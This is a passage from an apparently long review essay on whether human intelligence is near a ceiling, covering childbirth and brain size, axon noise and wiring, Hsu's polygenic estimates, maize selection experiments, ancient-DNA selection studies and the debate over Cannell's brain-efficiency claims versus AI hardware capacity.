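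Some of the evidence that the pelvis limited brain size comes from UK Biobank, a health database of British volunteers. According to *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co-Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, people with wider birth canals walked more slowly and had a greater risk of hip arthritis, while those with narrower canals had more emergency caesareans. These are correlations, but they suggest that widening the canal has disadvantages. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends Washburn's basic idea but rejects the popular belief that human pregnancy is unusually short, which it isn't for a primate of our size. Metabolism and the pelvis could both have limited brain size, and *Humans as inverted bats* argues that researchers often mistake compatible explanations for rivals.

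A tight fit at birth may not mean that the human brain had grown as large as it could. Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, measured birth canals in three dimensions and compared them with newborn heads across a wide range of primates. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but bushbabies and squirrel monkeys had tighter ones, and in squirrel monkeys the newborn's head was larger than the canal.

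*Humans are not unique*, a review of birth in mammals, explains how selection can produce a tight fit at birth. Larger babies survive better until they are too large to pass through the birth canal, when fitness drops sharply. Average size therefore ends up near that limit, and a few babies exceed it. This can happen in species with small brains as well as in those with large brains.

The pelvis also limits the brain's size only at birth, and the human brain more than triples in size afterwards. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes most of our brain's size to fast fetal growth that continues into infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes. Even longer growth would produce a larger adult brain without a wider pelvis, though the child would presumably depend on its parents for longer. Yudkowsky adds that mothers have survived giving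 birth to people with unusually large heads, and that Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours. He infers that recent selection for larger brains has not been strong.

### Wiring and delay

Suppose that food and birth no longer limited brain size and the human brain doubled in volume. Every distance inside it would grow by a factor of 1.26, the cube root of 2, so signals would take 26 percent longer to cross it. Thicker axons, the fibres that carry signals away from a neuron, could offset this delay. But Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes signals only about 40 percent faster, so speed grows roughly as the square root of width.

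To make up for the longer distance, each long axon would have to be 1.26² = 1.59 times as wide. Because it would also be 1.26 times as long, it would use twice the energy and take up about 3.2 times the space. The brain has only doubled in volume, so the wiring would fill a larger share of it and leave less room for cell bodies.

In species with larger brains, axons are thicker, but not by enough to keep signal delays constant, and even with this compromise wiring takes up a larger share of the brain's volume. Larger brains also divide into more specialised areas, with many connections inside each area and few between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Fox that this division, which researchers had taken as a hallmark of intelligence, may be only a way of coping with the shortage of long connections.

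How quickly the returns from a larger brain diminish depends partly on its cells. In rodents, neurons grow larger as the brain does, so a brain of twice the mass has only about 60 percent more neurons, and one with 100 billion neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. Jon Kaas and colleagues found in 2007 that most primate neurons hardly grow as the brain does, so doubling the brain's mass nearly doubles the number of neurons. Primate brains evolved from the same basic kind of cell, so it is risky to treat one animal group's difficulties as limits on all brains.

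Studies of people suggest that shorter communication routes in the brain help intelligence. In 2009 Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues used brain scans to estimate how many intermediate areas a signal passes through between two regions, and found that people with shorter paths tended to have higher IQs. In the same year Edward Bullmore and colleagues recorded magnetic fields from the scalps of 29 healthy people. Those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain regions had the best working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once.

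Neither result shows that adding connections to a given brain would improve it, and 29 people is a small sample. But if the connections cause the difference, evolution saved energy and space in most people by leaving out connections that would have made them cleverer. That would support the weak claim even if the neurons themselves stayed the same.

### Why axons can't become much thinner

Smaller neurons with thinner axons would shorten the distances and leave room for more cells, but noise soon becomes a problem. A neuron produces signals by opening ion channels, protein valves in its membrane that let charged atoms through. Heat makes each channel open and close at random, so a reliable signal depends on many channels acting together. A thin axon has fewer channels, and its higher electrical resistance means the current through each one changes the axon's voltage more. In a thin enough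 axon, a single channel that opens by accident can set off a full signal even though the neuron did not fire.

Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to open when needed. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated how thin an axon could be with the channels neurons have. He told Fox that axons became "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

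*Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* gives a lower limit, 80 to 100 nanometres, from calculations by Faisal and colleagues. The difference matters less than it may seem, because halving an axon's width would save three quarters of its volume but, by the square-root rule, slow its signals by about 30 percent. The limit also affects only the thinnest fibres, since *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that axons wider than 500 nanometres conduct reliably.

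Shrinking other parts of the neuron causes similar problems. In the simulations in *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, compartments less than 5 micrometres across fired more than 10 times a second with no input, and those below 2 micrometres fired about 30 times a second. The smallest compartments also appeared to have too little room for the mitochondria needed to power their signals.

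Laughlin expects brains to face diminishing returns rather than a hard limit like the speed of light. The biologist Gerhard Roth offers another reason to think neurons have little room for improvement. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains, yet their circuits for vision, smell and navigation share the same basic arrangement. Evolution may have found the best arrangement available, at least for circuits made of neurons.

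### Costs of better memory and attention

Gizmodo's *Why our minds have probably evolved as far as they can go* reports that Hills and Hertwig also cite exceptional people and the effects of stimulants as evidence that better memory or attention has drawbacks. Savants, people with photographic memories and some genetically isolated populations with above-average IQ have higher rates of autism, extreme synaesthesia (in which one sense triggers another) and other neural disorders. Stimulants such as Ritalin help people with attention disorders but can worsen performance in people with a normal attention span. Hills gives the example of a driver who concentrates so hard on a car in the blind spot that he misses another swerving into his lane.

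The evidence from exceptional people is weak. Researchers identify savants by their combination of great skill and disability, so savants are a poor guide to the effects of a good memory in general. Small isolated populations tend to accumulate inherited disorders whatever their members' IQ, because relatives often have children together.

The stimulant findings are stronger because they concern changes in healthy people. If increasing a drug's effect makes attention worse, the chemical system it acts on was already close to its best setting for attention, given the rest of the brain. Stimulants don't add neurons or shorten the paths between brain areas, so the findings don't test those changes. They are still a good reason to doubt that a pill could greatly improve a healthy brain. They don't justify Gizmodo's headline, and the article itself says that a more radical adaptation might increase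 intelligence dramatically.

### What the chimpanzee comparison can show

Bostrom inferred from the small difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains that the returns on added brain size are high, which would make further gains cheap for anyone who can buy more hardware. Cornélio and colleagues list brain volumes of 320 to 480 cubic centimetres for chimpanzees and 1,250 to 1,400 for humans, a ratio of about 3.3 at the midpoints.

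The inference assumes that the extra size produced the extra intelligence. Yudkowsky expects large returns from improving machines, but he thinks the size ratio "tells us very little", because most of the difference probably lies in how the two brains process information. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an *Australopithecus* brain had only needed to grow to become human, the change would probably have taken much less time.

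He draws a more limited conclusion. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If further thinking brings little benefit, selection should shrink the brain and save energy. Human ancestors' brains grew instead, so both the extra thinking and the extra tissue must have remained worth the energy. This rules out theories in which every improvement in thinking requires, say, a hundredfold increase in hardware. It does not show how much a larger brain would gain if its methods stayed the same.

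Neuron counts complicate the idea that our brains have a special design. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* found that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is about what one would expect in a primate, and is not the highest among primates. On these figures, the human brain is a large but ordinary primate brain, with nearly three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or an orangutan's. Many accounts nonetheless describe the whole human cortex as overdeveloped, and Yudkowsky once credited the growth of the frontal cortex with much of the difference between us and chimpanzees.

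That makes size more important than Yudkowsky's account suggests, but counts for the whole cortex can't show whether the prefrontal part, the region behind the forehead that is important for planning, gained a larger share of the neurons. They also omit the pattern of connections, which could differ greatly between two brains with the same number of cells.

Differences among people give little evidence that a larger brain alone makes someone much more intelligent. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ, which would account for 9 percent of the variation in IQ. Childhood nutrition or illness may produce part of that correlation. Some people have brains 25 percent larger than average without being superintelligent. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human ability, did not seem to have a brain even twice the usual size.

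Much of the gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees may also come from language. Humans are more numerous and can build on what others have learned, so the Moon landing depended on many people's knowledge as well as on larger brains. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that a species crosses once, tripling our brains would not bring the same gain again. Yudkowsky replies that we may be barely past the threshold, since people can't copy skills directly from one mind to another. He concedes that the first small amount of sharing might have brought a larger gain than all the improvements still to come. The chimpanzee comparison is consistent with both possibilities, so it doesn't establish that further gains would be easy.

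### Which limits would remain

The limits that diet and childbirth place on brain size don't apply to machines, and modern people have already escaped much of the dietary limit. Removing both limits could allow larger brains, which supports the weak claim, but the gain in intelligence might be modest because the extra tissue would still be made of neurons.

Slow signals, bulky wiring and noisy channels would affect any animal brain, including an enlarged human one. They are the best biological evidence for the near-ceiling view, if that view is about neurons. Even for neurons, they suggest diminishing returns more than a fixed maximum, and the evidence on direct connections suggests that most people are somewhat below what brain tissue like theirs allows. A mind made of other components would have its own speeds and error rates, which can't be learned by measuring axons.

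Human brains also face more general shortages of time, data and communication. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths argues that three restrictions shape much of human thought. A person has less than a million hours to learn, has one brain to think with, and can't copy its contents into anyone else's. Griffiths argues that machines need not share these limits. The language model GPT-3 was trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person more than 5,000 years of nonstop speaking to produce. Machines can also copy what one has learned directly to another.

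Even so, every thinker has finite time, data and computing power. Data is scarce for machines too in fields such as particle physics and cosmology, and a distant space probe would have little power and a slow connection to Earth.

Griffiths's example of the Rubik's cube shows how much a solver can gain from extra computation. Researchers used a great deal of computation to prove that the cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves or fewer, and they can store the shortest solutions in an enormous table. The fastest human solvers use methods that fit in a short booklet and take around 50 moves. The extra computation therefore saves about 30 moves, and no amount of intelligence can shorten the solutions to the hardest positions any further. If most important tasks offered similarly small savings, the near-ceiling view would hold for minds of every kind, but we can't learn from studies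 of the brain whether they do.

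## Human genetic variation and recent selection

People differ in intelligence partly because of their genes. If some combination of existing gene versions would produce a person far more intelligent than anyone yet born, human brains fall well short of what brain tissue can do. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) argues in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that such a combination exists. Breeding experiments and DNA from ancient skeletons allow a partial check on his reasoning.

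### Thousands of small effects

Hsu measures intelligence by the general factor, g, which summarises a person's results on many kinds of mental test in a single number. This works because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. IQ tests estimate g on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15.

In twin and adoption studies, genetic differences account for at least half of the variation in g, and perhaps 80 percent. These figures apply to people who grew up in reasonably good conditions, and can be much lower where poverty or poor schooling holds some people back. No single gene has much effect. When Hsu wrote about the subject for the magazine Nautilus, the largest known effect of any one variant (a version of the DNA at a site where people differ) was less than one IQ point. Traits that depend on many such variants, such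 as g and height, are called polygenic.

The effects of these variants mostly seem to add up. If one variant raises a score by half a point and another does the same, a person with both usually gains about one point, whatever other variants that person has. Geneticists call the variation explained by such sums additive variance. Family resemblance fits this pattern. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, and those of ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half as much of their variable DNA, correlate at 0.38.

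### Why nobody has the best genome

Each generation adds new copying errors to the DNA, and most of those that affect a complicated organ make it work slightly worse. Selection removes harmful variants, but it takes longer to remove those that do less harm. A standard result is that mutation and removal balance when the variant's frequency is about u/s, where u is the rate at which mutation creates the variant and s is the fraction by which one copy reduces fitness. If u is one in 100 million and s is 0.01 percent, about one chromosome copy in 10,000 carries the variant.

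Each such variant is rare, but there may be a great many of them. With 200,000 sites of this kind and two copies of each chromosome, the average person would carry 40 harmful variants, and only about one person in 200 million billion would carry none. This burden is called the mutation load. If enough of these variants affect the brain, no living person has the best brain that human genes could produce, even if selection has already raised the average as far as it can.

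Hsu's variants are more common than this. He estimates that the rarer version at a typical site has a frequency of 10 to 20 percent and usually lowers intelligence. By the same formula, a harmful variant could stay at 10 percent only if it reduced fitness by about one part in ten million, which is too little for selection to have much effect compared with chance. So the common variants that lower intelligence must have almost no net effect on fitness. Some may affect thinking too little to change how many children people have, and replacing those would do little harm. Others may have a benefit elsewhere in the body that would be lost if they were replaced, which is the kind of hidden drawback to enhancement that Algernon's law predicts.

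### Hsu's calculation

A simple case shows how Hsu gets from small effects to an enormous total. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally and independently, and that half of all chromosome copies carry the favourable version of each. Because people have two copies of each chromosome, everyone has 20,000 chances to inherit a favourable version, and the average person inherits 10,000. As with coin tosses, the standard deviation is

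√(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 70.7

The best possible genome has all 20,000 favourable versions, 10,000 more than average. The standard deviation is 70.7, so this genome is about 141 standard deviations above the mean.

The answer is so large because favourable and unfavourable versions nearly cancel out in any one person. Hsu guesses that von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, which in this example would take only about 424 extra favourable versions, or 4 percent of the 10,000 available. Chance alone will almost certainly never produce the best genome, because the odds against it are a number with about 6,000 digits.

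The total possible gain is smaller when the unfavourable versions are rarer, because the average person carries fewer of them. If there are N sites and the unfavourable version at each has frequency p, the best genome lies √(2Np/(1 − p)) standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 sites, this distance is 141 standard deviations when p is 50 percent, 47 when p is 10 percent and 14 when p is 1 percent.

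Hsu's own estimate is about 100 standard deviations, but his calculation leaves out these frequencies. Elsewhere in the same paper, he describes an average person with 1,000 unfavourable variants and a person three standard deviations higher with 900. At that rate, removing all 1,000 would gain only 30 standard deviations. In Nautilus, he converted the 100 standard deviations into more than 1,000 IQ points, but 30 would be 450 points.

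The estimate of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Among several thousand people, Hsu found that pairs differed at about 40 more sites for each standard deviation of difference in the trait. But any two people in his sample differed at about 261,000 sites, and even after averaging, random fluctuations of 50 to 100 sites exceeded this 40-site effect. He therefore treats the result mainly as evidence that the number of variants is not much larger than 10,000. If only 100 variants mattered, each at a frequency of one half, the best genome would still be 14 standard deviations above average, more than twice as far as his guess for von Neumann.

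### Adding up far beyond the known range

Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules the idea of turning every intelligence gene up to its maximum like a knob, and objects that Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. The first complaint is partly about whether the genes' effects add up. Hsu offers evidence that they do among existing people, who all lie within a few standard deviations of the average, and then extrapolates the same linear relationship to 100 standard deviations.

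A curve can look straight over the short range found in living people. Suppose that ability is 20(1 − e^(−z/20)), where z is the number of standard deviations by which a person's genetic total exceeds the average. Ability is then 0.98 at z = 1 and 2.8 at z = 3, so a researcher would see almost no bend. At z = 141 it is just under 20. Test makers also adjust IQ scores to fit a bell curve, which could hide a slight bend altogether.

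Hsu explains why additivity among living people is weak evidence about the extreme. When the unfavourable versions are rare, few people carry two that interact, so differences between people look additive even if the underlying biology isn't. But their rarity also means that the best genome would have the common version at every site. If unfavourable versions have a frequency of 10 percent, about two thirds of people already have only the common versions at any two given sites. The common versions evidently work well together in pairs, so they are less likely to interfere with each other when all are combined. The total gain could still level off.

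Side effects also grow with distance from the average. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports a genetic correlation of 0.26 between years of schooling and brain volume. If we extrapolate linearly, as Hsu does, a genome 100 standard deviations above average for schooling would also be about 26 above average for brain volume. The problems of birth, energy and wiring would limit brain size long before that. An engineer could choose only variants that don't affect brain size, but would have fewer to choose from.

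An IQ of 1,000 does not correspond to anything a test has measured. An IQ score describes how someone compares with other people. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, an IQ of around 200. Hsu himself doubts that scores are meaningful near 1,000, though he is confident that such a person would surpass everyone who has ever lived.

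Within the measured range, higher scores seem to bring further achievement. Hsu cites a long-running study of gifted children who took a university entrance test before age 13. All were in the top 1 percent, but by middle age the highest-scoring fifth were six times as likely as the lowest fifth to hold a patent, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in science or engineering at a leading university. Tenure partly reflects competition for a fixed number of jobs, so a small advantage in ability could produce a large difference in outcome. Still, the study gives no sign that ability stops mattering at about the one-in-10,000 level, which the highest-scoring group had reached.

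### What happened to the maize

Breeders have tested whether selection can move a polygenic trait far outside its original range. In 1896 researchers in Illinois began selecting maize for the oil and protein in its kernels, with separate lines for high and low values. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after 100 generations. Oil started at 4 to 6 percent, then rose to 20 percent in the high line and fell to 1 percent in the low line. Protein started at 8 to 12 percent, then rose to 32 percent in the high line and fell to 4 percent in the low line.

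The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, put the gap between the high-oil and low-oil lines at about 32 times the original standard deviation. Most of that gap comes from the high line's rise. If oil began at 5 percent, the high line gained 15 percentage points, or about 25 standard deviations, while the low line lost 4 points. Chickens have changed similarly. Wild hens lay roughly one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day, a rate that Hsu thinks no wild hen ever reached.

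*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 sites in the genome contributed to the difference in oil in the maize, none accounting for more than 2 percent of it. New mutations probably helped too, as they seem to have done in flour beetles selected for weight over 130 generations, according to *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection*. Hsu's calculation requires all the gain to be available in the original population, which these experiments therefore don't show. But the highest value in a population can, as they demonstrate, be far below what the species can reach.

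The high lines were still responding after 100 generations, but the low lines had stopped. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the low-oil line had almost no oil left and suggests that the low-protein line had reached the minimum protein a seed needs to stay viable. The plants had not run out of genetic variation. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* reports that oil and protein rose again rapidly when breeders reversed selection after 48 generations.

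The low-oil line shows how Hsu's method can miss physical limits. If the line's oil content had fallen by as many standard deviations as the high line's rose, its kernels would have contained minus 10 percent oil, which is impossible. Adding up the effects of variants cannot reveal such a limit, because the sum measures how much the genes can vary, not what a kernel or a brain can physically do. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for intelligence, but brains have to coordinate many parts, whereas a kernel can become oilier by storing more oil. The maize is good evidence that human intelligence could rise by several standard deviations, but much weaker evidence that it could rise by 100.

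Raising intelligence by even several standard deviations would be slow by present methods. A hundred human generations take about 2,900 years. In *Nautilus*, Hsu expected that choosing among ten embryos could raise a child's IQ by 15 or more points. Gwern Branwen's *Embryo selection* puts the upper bound for selection using common variants at 9 points, and the gain with the best predictor of 2016 at about 3. Producing the best genome would require thousands of precise edits to one embryo, and knowing which variants affect intelligence and which merely sit near those that do.

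### Selection over the last 10,000 years

The near-ceiling view would gain support if selection had long favoured higher intelligence without raising it. Ancient DNA allows a rough test, because researchers can calculate a polygenic score for a skeleton by adding up its genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people today.

Akbari and colleagues did this with DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years and from 6,438 modern people. They looked for steady trends within populations that migration, mixture and chance could not explain. The score for intelligence-test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The scores for years of schooling and household income rose by 0.63 and 1.12. The trend has been close to zero for about the past 2,000 years.

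These trends could be an artefact of ancestry that the method failed to correct for, so Akbari and colleagues recalculated the schooling trend with effect sizes estimated in East Asia, where population history is unrelated to Europe's. The trend appeared again, and it also appeared, though only weakly, with effect sizes from comparisons within families. They found no trend in the score for brain volume, so whatever selection favoured, it did not noticeably enlarge the brain.

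A smaller study, *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, also found a rising score for general cognition in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, many of whom are probably in the larger sample too. The part of the score from DNA regions linked to language did not change. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* tested 104 variants associated with dyslexia and found no evidence of selection for or against them over 15,000 years. Selection does not seem to have raised all mental abilities together.

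### What the scores measure in people who never took a test

A polygenic score captures only some of the genetic differences that affect test results, so one standard deviation of the score corresponds to much less than 15 IQ points. If a score explained a tenth of the variation in test results, a rise of 0.74 standard deviations would correspond to about 3.5 IQ points, although variants that the score misses may have changed too. Upbringing can make a far larger difference. According to Hsu, raw scores on some tests rose by the equivalent of 30 points over about a century, much too quickly for selection to be the cause.

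The scores may also track something other than intelligence. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, David Reich, one of the ancient-DNA study's authors, notes that the schooling score correlates with body fat, walking pace and especially the age at which women have their first child. He speculates that selection may have acted on a tendency to plan ahead or postpone rewards, or to have fewer children and invest more in each. Ancient farmers had no schools, and nobody can test whether those with higher scores solved problems better.

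When asked why evolution had not already maximised intelligence, Reich replied that either a high or a low value of such a trait can be an advantage, depending on circumstances. In Iceland, the average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.1 standard deviations during the last century because people with lower scores had more children. A century of decline at that pace would undo more than 1,000 years of the earlier rise.

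### Had human intelligence reached an equilibrium?

If the scores track intelligence even roughly, West Eurasians were not at a stable fitness optimum for it 10,000 years ago. Farming and larger settlements probably moved the optimum, and the population evolved towards it. Akbari and colleagues estimate that after such a move, selection pushes a trait towards its new optimum for about 100 generations, or 2,900 years, and then mostly reduces variation around it. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Reich said that selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago and then faded. The population may have reached a new equilibrium, or opposing pressures may have cancelled out over the last 2,000 years. Iceland's recent decline suggests that any equilibrium has not lasted everywhere.

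A ceiling probably doesn't explain the halt. People today still vary widely in the same score, and many are well above the average. If those above the average had more children than everyone else, the average would rise again, just as oil content did in the low-oil maize when breeders reversed the selection.

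## How close the brain is to physical limits

A machine made of other components might avoid the problems neurons have with noisy axons and long wiring, but physics also limits how much computation any computer can get from a joule of energy. If human brains are already close to that limit, machines would have little room to do better per joule. That would give the near-ceiling view some support that doesn't depend on the peculiarities of brain tissue.

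### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release heat. Before the erasure the bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0, so the device has fewer possible states than before. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let the total number of possible states shrink, so the surroundings have to gain what the device loses, which they do by warming up. The least possible heat is kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this Landauer limit is

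1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

Johnston's *Wiping data will cost you energy* (2012) describes the first measurement of such a small release of heat. Physicists used a laser to hold a tiny bead in either of two wells and tracked it as it moved between them.

At 3 × 10^−21 joules per bit, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Common estimates put the number of signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons, at 10^14 to 10^15 a second. The brain therefore uses enough energy per signal to erase between 7 million and 70 million bits, so it looks about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than it could be.

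Yudkowsky made a similar claim in 2021, in a passage quoted in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*. He argued that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again.

Both figures depend on how much computation a synaptic event performs. If one event is equivalent to many erasures, or if carrying the signal to the synapse uses a lot of energy, comparing the event with a single erasure understates the brain's efficiency.

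### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI hardware, concluded in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the practical limit for a computer of its size.

Cannell starts with reliability. Heat shakes every component, so a bit needs an energy barrier to stop it flipping by accident. If the barrier is E, the chance of an accidental flip is roughly e^(−E/kT). At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts fails about 2 percent of the time, while one of 1 electronvolt fails less than once in 10^16 tries. An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^−19 joules, more than 50 times the Landauer limit. Ordinary computers discard all of this energy whenever they change a bit, so he counts all of it.

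Cannell next treats a synaptic event as a multiplication, in which the synapse scales an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The size of the result depends on how many charged particles cross the membrane. A count of N particles varies randomly by about √N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell's figure is 100,000. Moving that many at the brain's low voltage takes about 7,000 electronvolts per event, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain.

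The result depends heavily on the precision Cannell assumes. Measurements he cites from one brain region suggest that synapses average about 5 bits, for which the same rule requires only about 1,000 particles. He replies that the most precise synapses account for most of the total energy, because each extra bit of precision multiplies the energy by four.

He then adds the energy needed to move signals. He models a wire as a row of elements, each about a nanometre long and using up to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit. His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of fibres carrying an average of 10 bits a second, which would take about 1 watt.

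Wiring and synapses together need between 1.1 and 2 watts. The brain uses 20 watts, which is 10 to 18 times as much, rather than ten million times. Cannell uses a budget of 10 watts, which halves the gap.

Cannell also finds that computer chips are getting close to the same limits. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, used a few hundred electrons for each switch of a transistor in 2021. He estimates that ordinary electronics could at best do 10 to 100 times better. On his figures, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement in hardware by the time they match the brain. If the brain were a million times worse than the limit, they could expect about a million-fold improvement after matching it.

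### Objections to the physics

The reply *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each of these energy requirements. A bit may need a high energy barrier to keep it stable, but a device can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to use large numbers of charged particles. A digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 electronvolts, about 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

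Some computers could use less energy per operation than even the Landauer limit, because the limit applies only to erasing information. *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures* traces this idea to Charles Bennett, who in 1973 began to study algorithms that save energy by making more of their steps reversible, so they erase less. Later work examined how much extra time and memory these savings require.

Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which erase bits and send signals along ordinary wires. Reversible computers may never be practical at room temperature, and light is too bulky for the short connections inside a chip. He conceded that he should have said "limits for conventional computation". A limit on conventional computers is a limit on present engineering, so it could bear on forecasts for the next few decades but not on the ceiling in principle.

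The dispute about erasure is harder to settle. DaemonicSigil's *Time and Energy Costs to Erase a Bit* calculates that a device could erase a bit very reliably using close to the minimum energy if it changed its energy barriers slowly. Cannell objected that the calculation left out the energy needed to move the barriers. Mike Frank, a reversible computing specialist whose work both sides had cited, agreed that more complicated methods can get nearer to the minimum, but said that they generally take longer and that most analyses ignore the energy needed to control them. By his account, Cannell's figure isn't a law of physics, but nobody has shown that a practical machine would do much better.

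Before Cannell's essay came up for debate, two physicists had doubted that brains were near the limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon, and he expects this to be very far from the theoretical limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel says that nerves carrying a signal to kick a leg use far more energy than the few bits in the message require, partly because such a complicated system needs redundancy. Both accept that some biological processes are highly efficient, and Wolpert cites protein assembly.

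### The prize

In April 2023 a reader offered money for a check of Cannell's technical claims, and Cannell agreed to match it. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* drew more than a hundred comments. Yudkowsky asked how a synapse could be near any limit when it releases some 10,000 molecules to pass on one signal and then has to pump them back. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores and adjusts the strength of its connection, so it needs the molecules for precision and learning as well as for the signal. Yudkowsky was not persuaded that these functions required so many molecules.

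The organiser announced four winners that July, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, and gave each $150. Winners had to contribute new technical arguments, and the organiser did not rule on who was right. One winner, spxtr, calculated the heat loss of a commercial coaxial cable and found that it would be lower than Cannell's bound on wires allows. The cable is a good counterexample to a universal bound but a weaker one to his claim about brains, because thick cables save energy by taking up space, and a million kilometres of them would not fit in a skull.

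The contest's organiser had once given a talk in favour of Cannell's view, but was "much more skeptical" after the contest. He thought the model of wires as rows of tiny elements was probably invalid, though he still found much of the discussion of design trade-offs sensible. He described himself as a layman, so his change of mind is modest evidence, weaker than the arguments that persuaded him. On those arguments, the brain is far from the thermodynamic minimum, and how far it is from the best that engineers could build is unknown.

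### What efficiency leaves out

Even if Cannell's energy figures are all correct, his calculation would show that brains perform synaptic events efficiently, which is different from thinking efficiently. One commenter on the award post pointed out that a computer's operations per second measure work anyone can check, such as how many pairs of numbers it multiplies. A count of synaptic events doesn't measure useful work in this way until someone knows which events a task requires, and a better method might need a thousandth as many.

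Cannell's estimate excludes the methods that people learn, such as ways of discovering a theory or planning an investment. He does argue that the brain's circuits are well designed, and his main evidence is vision. A person can recognise a complicated image in a tenth of a second to a second. Because neurons need about 10 milliseconds per step, that allows only about 10 to 100 steps in a row, and it is hard to see how to remove many of them. But vision is hundreds of millions of years old, so its circuits are a poor guide to how many steps people waste in a recent skill such as proving theorems, which can take months.

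A critic of *Brain Efficiency* applied the argument to rats. By these measures, a rat's brain should look about as efficient as ours, because its neurons use similar chemistry and voltages and, as Herculano-Houzel found, about as much energy each. If near-perfect efficiency left no room for greater intelligence, nothing much more intelligent than a rat could have evolved.

Cannell attributes the difference to humans having a large primate brain and language. That may well be true, but it means that intelligence rose enormously through more neurons and a new way to share knowledge, while energy efficiency hardly changed. To support the near-ceiling view, he would also have to show that neither kind of change can happen again, and his energy figures aren't evidence either way.

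### Efficiency and capacity

Efficiency is how much computation a system does per joule, and capacity is how much it can do in total. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a reader compared birds with jet aircraft. Birds may use less energy per mile, but jets are faster and can carry passengers. An inefficient machine can likewise have far more capacity than a brain if it has enough power and hardware.

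AI can use far more power than a brain. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. At 20 watts each, that is enough to power about 47 million brains. If its chips needed 1,000 times as much energy as a brain to do the same thinking, the data centre could still do the work of about 47,000 brains.

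The electricity would not be expensive either. A machine that matched one person but used 1,000 times a brain's power would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A participant in the prize discussion noted that this is less than the minimum wage, and that chips would run short long before electricity did.

Cannell accepted most of this but pointed out that the total would still be finite. He put the world's power output at under 5 terawatts, enough for 250 million such machines if people used it for nothing else. Another participant replied that even a million machines, each as able as Einstein but thinking 1,000 times faster, might outdo all human scientists. When a critic accused Cannell of believing that humans are close to the highest possible intelligence, he said he certainly didn't. His argument is mainly about how quickly machines could improve on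 existing hardware.

So a limit on efficiency would make superhuman machines more expensive without ruling them out. A machine that used as much power as 47 million brains also wouldn't necessarily be 47 million times as intelligent as one person, or even much more intelligent. A city has millions of brains and may still lack anyone who can solve a particular problem. The middle claim depends on how much intelligence extra capacity adds, which can't be worked out from power consumption.

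### Speed and distance

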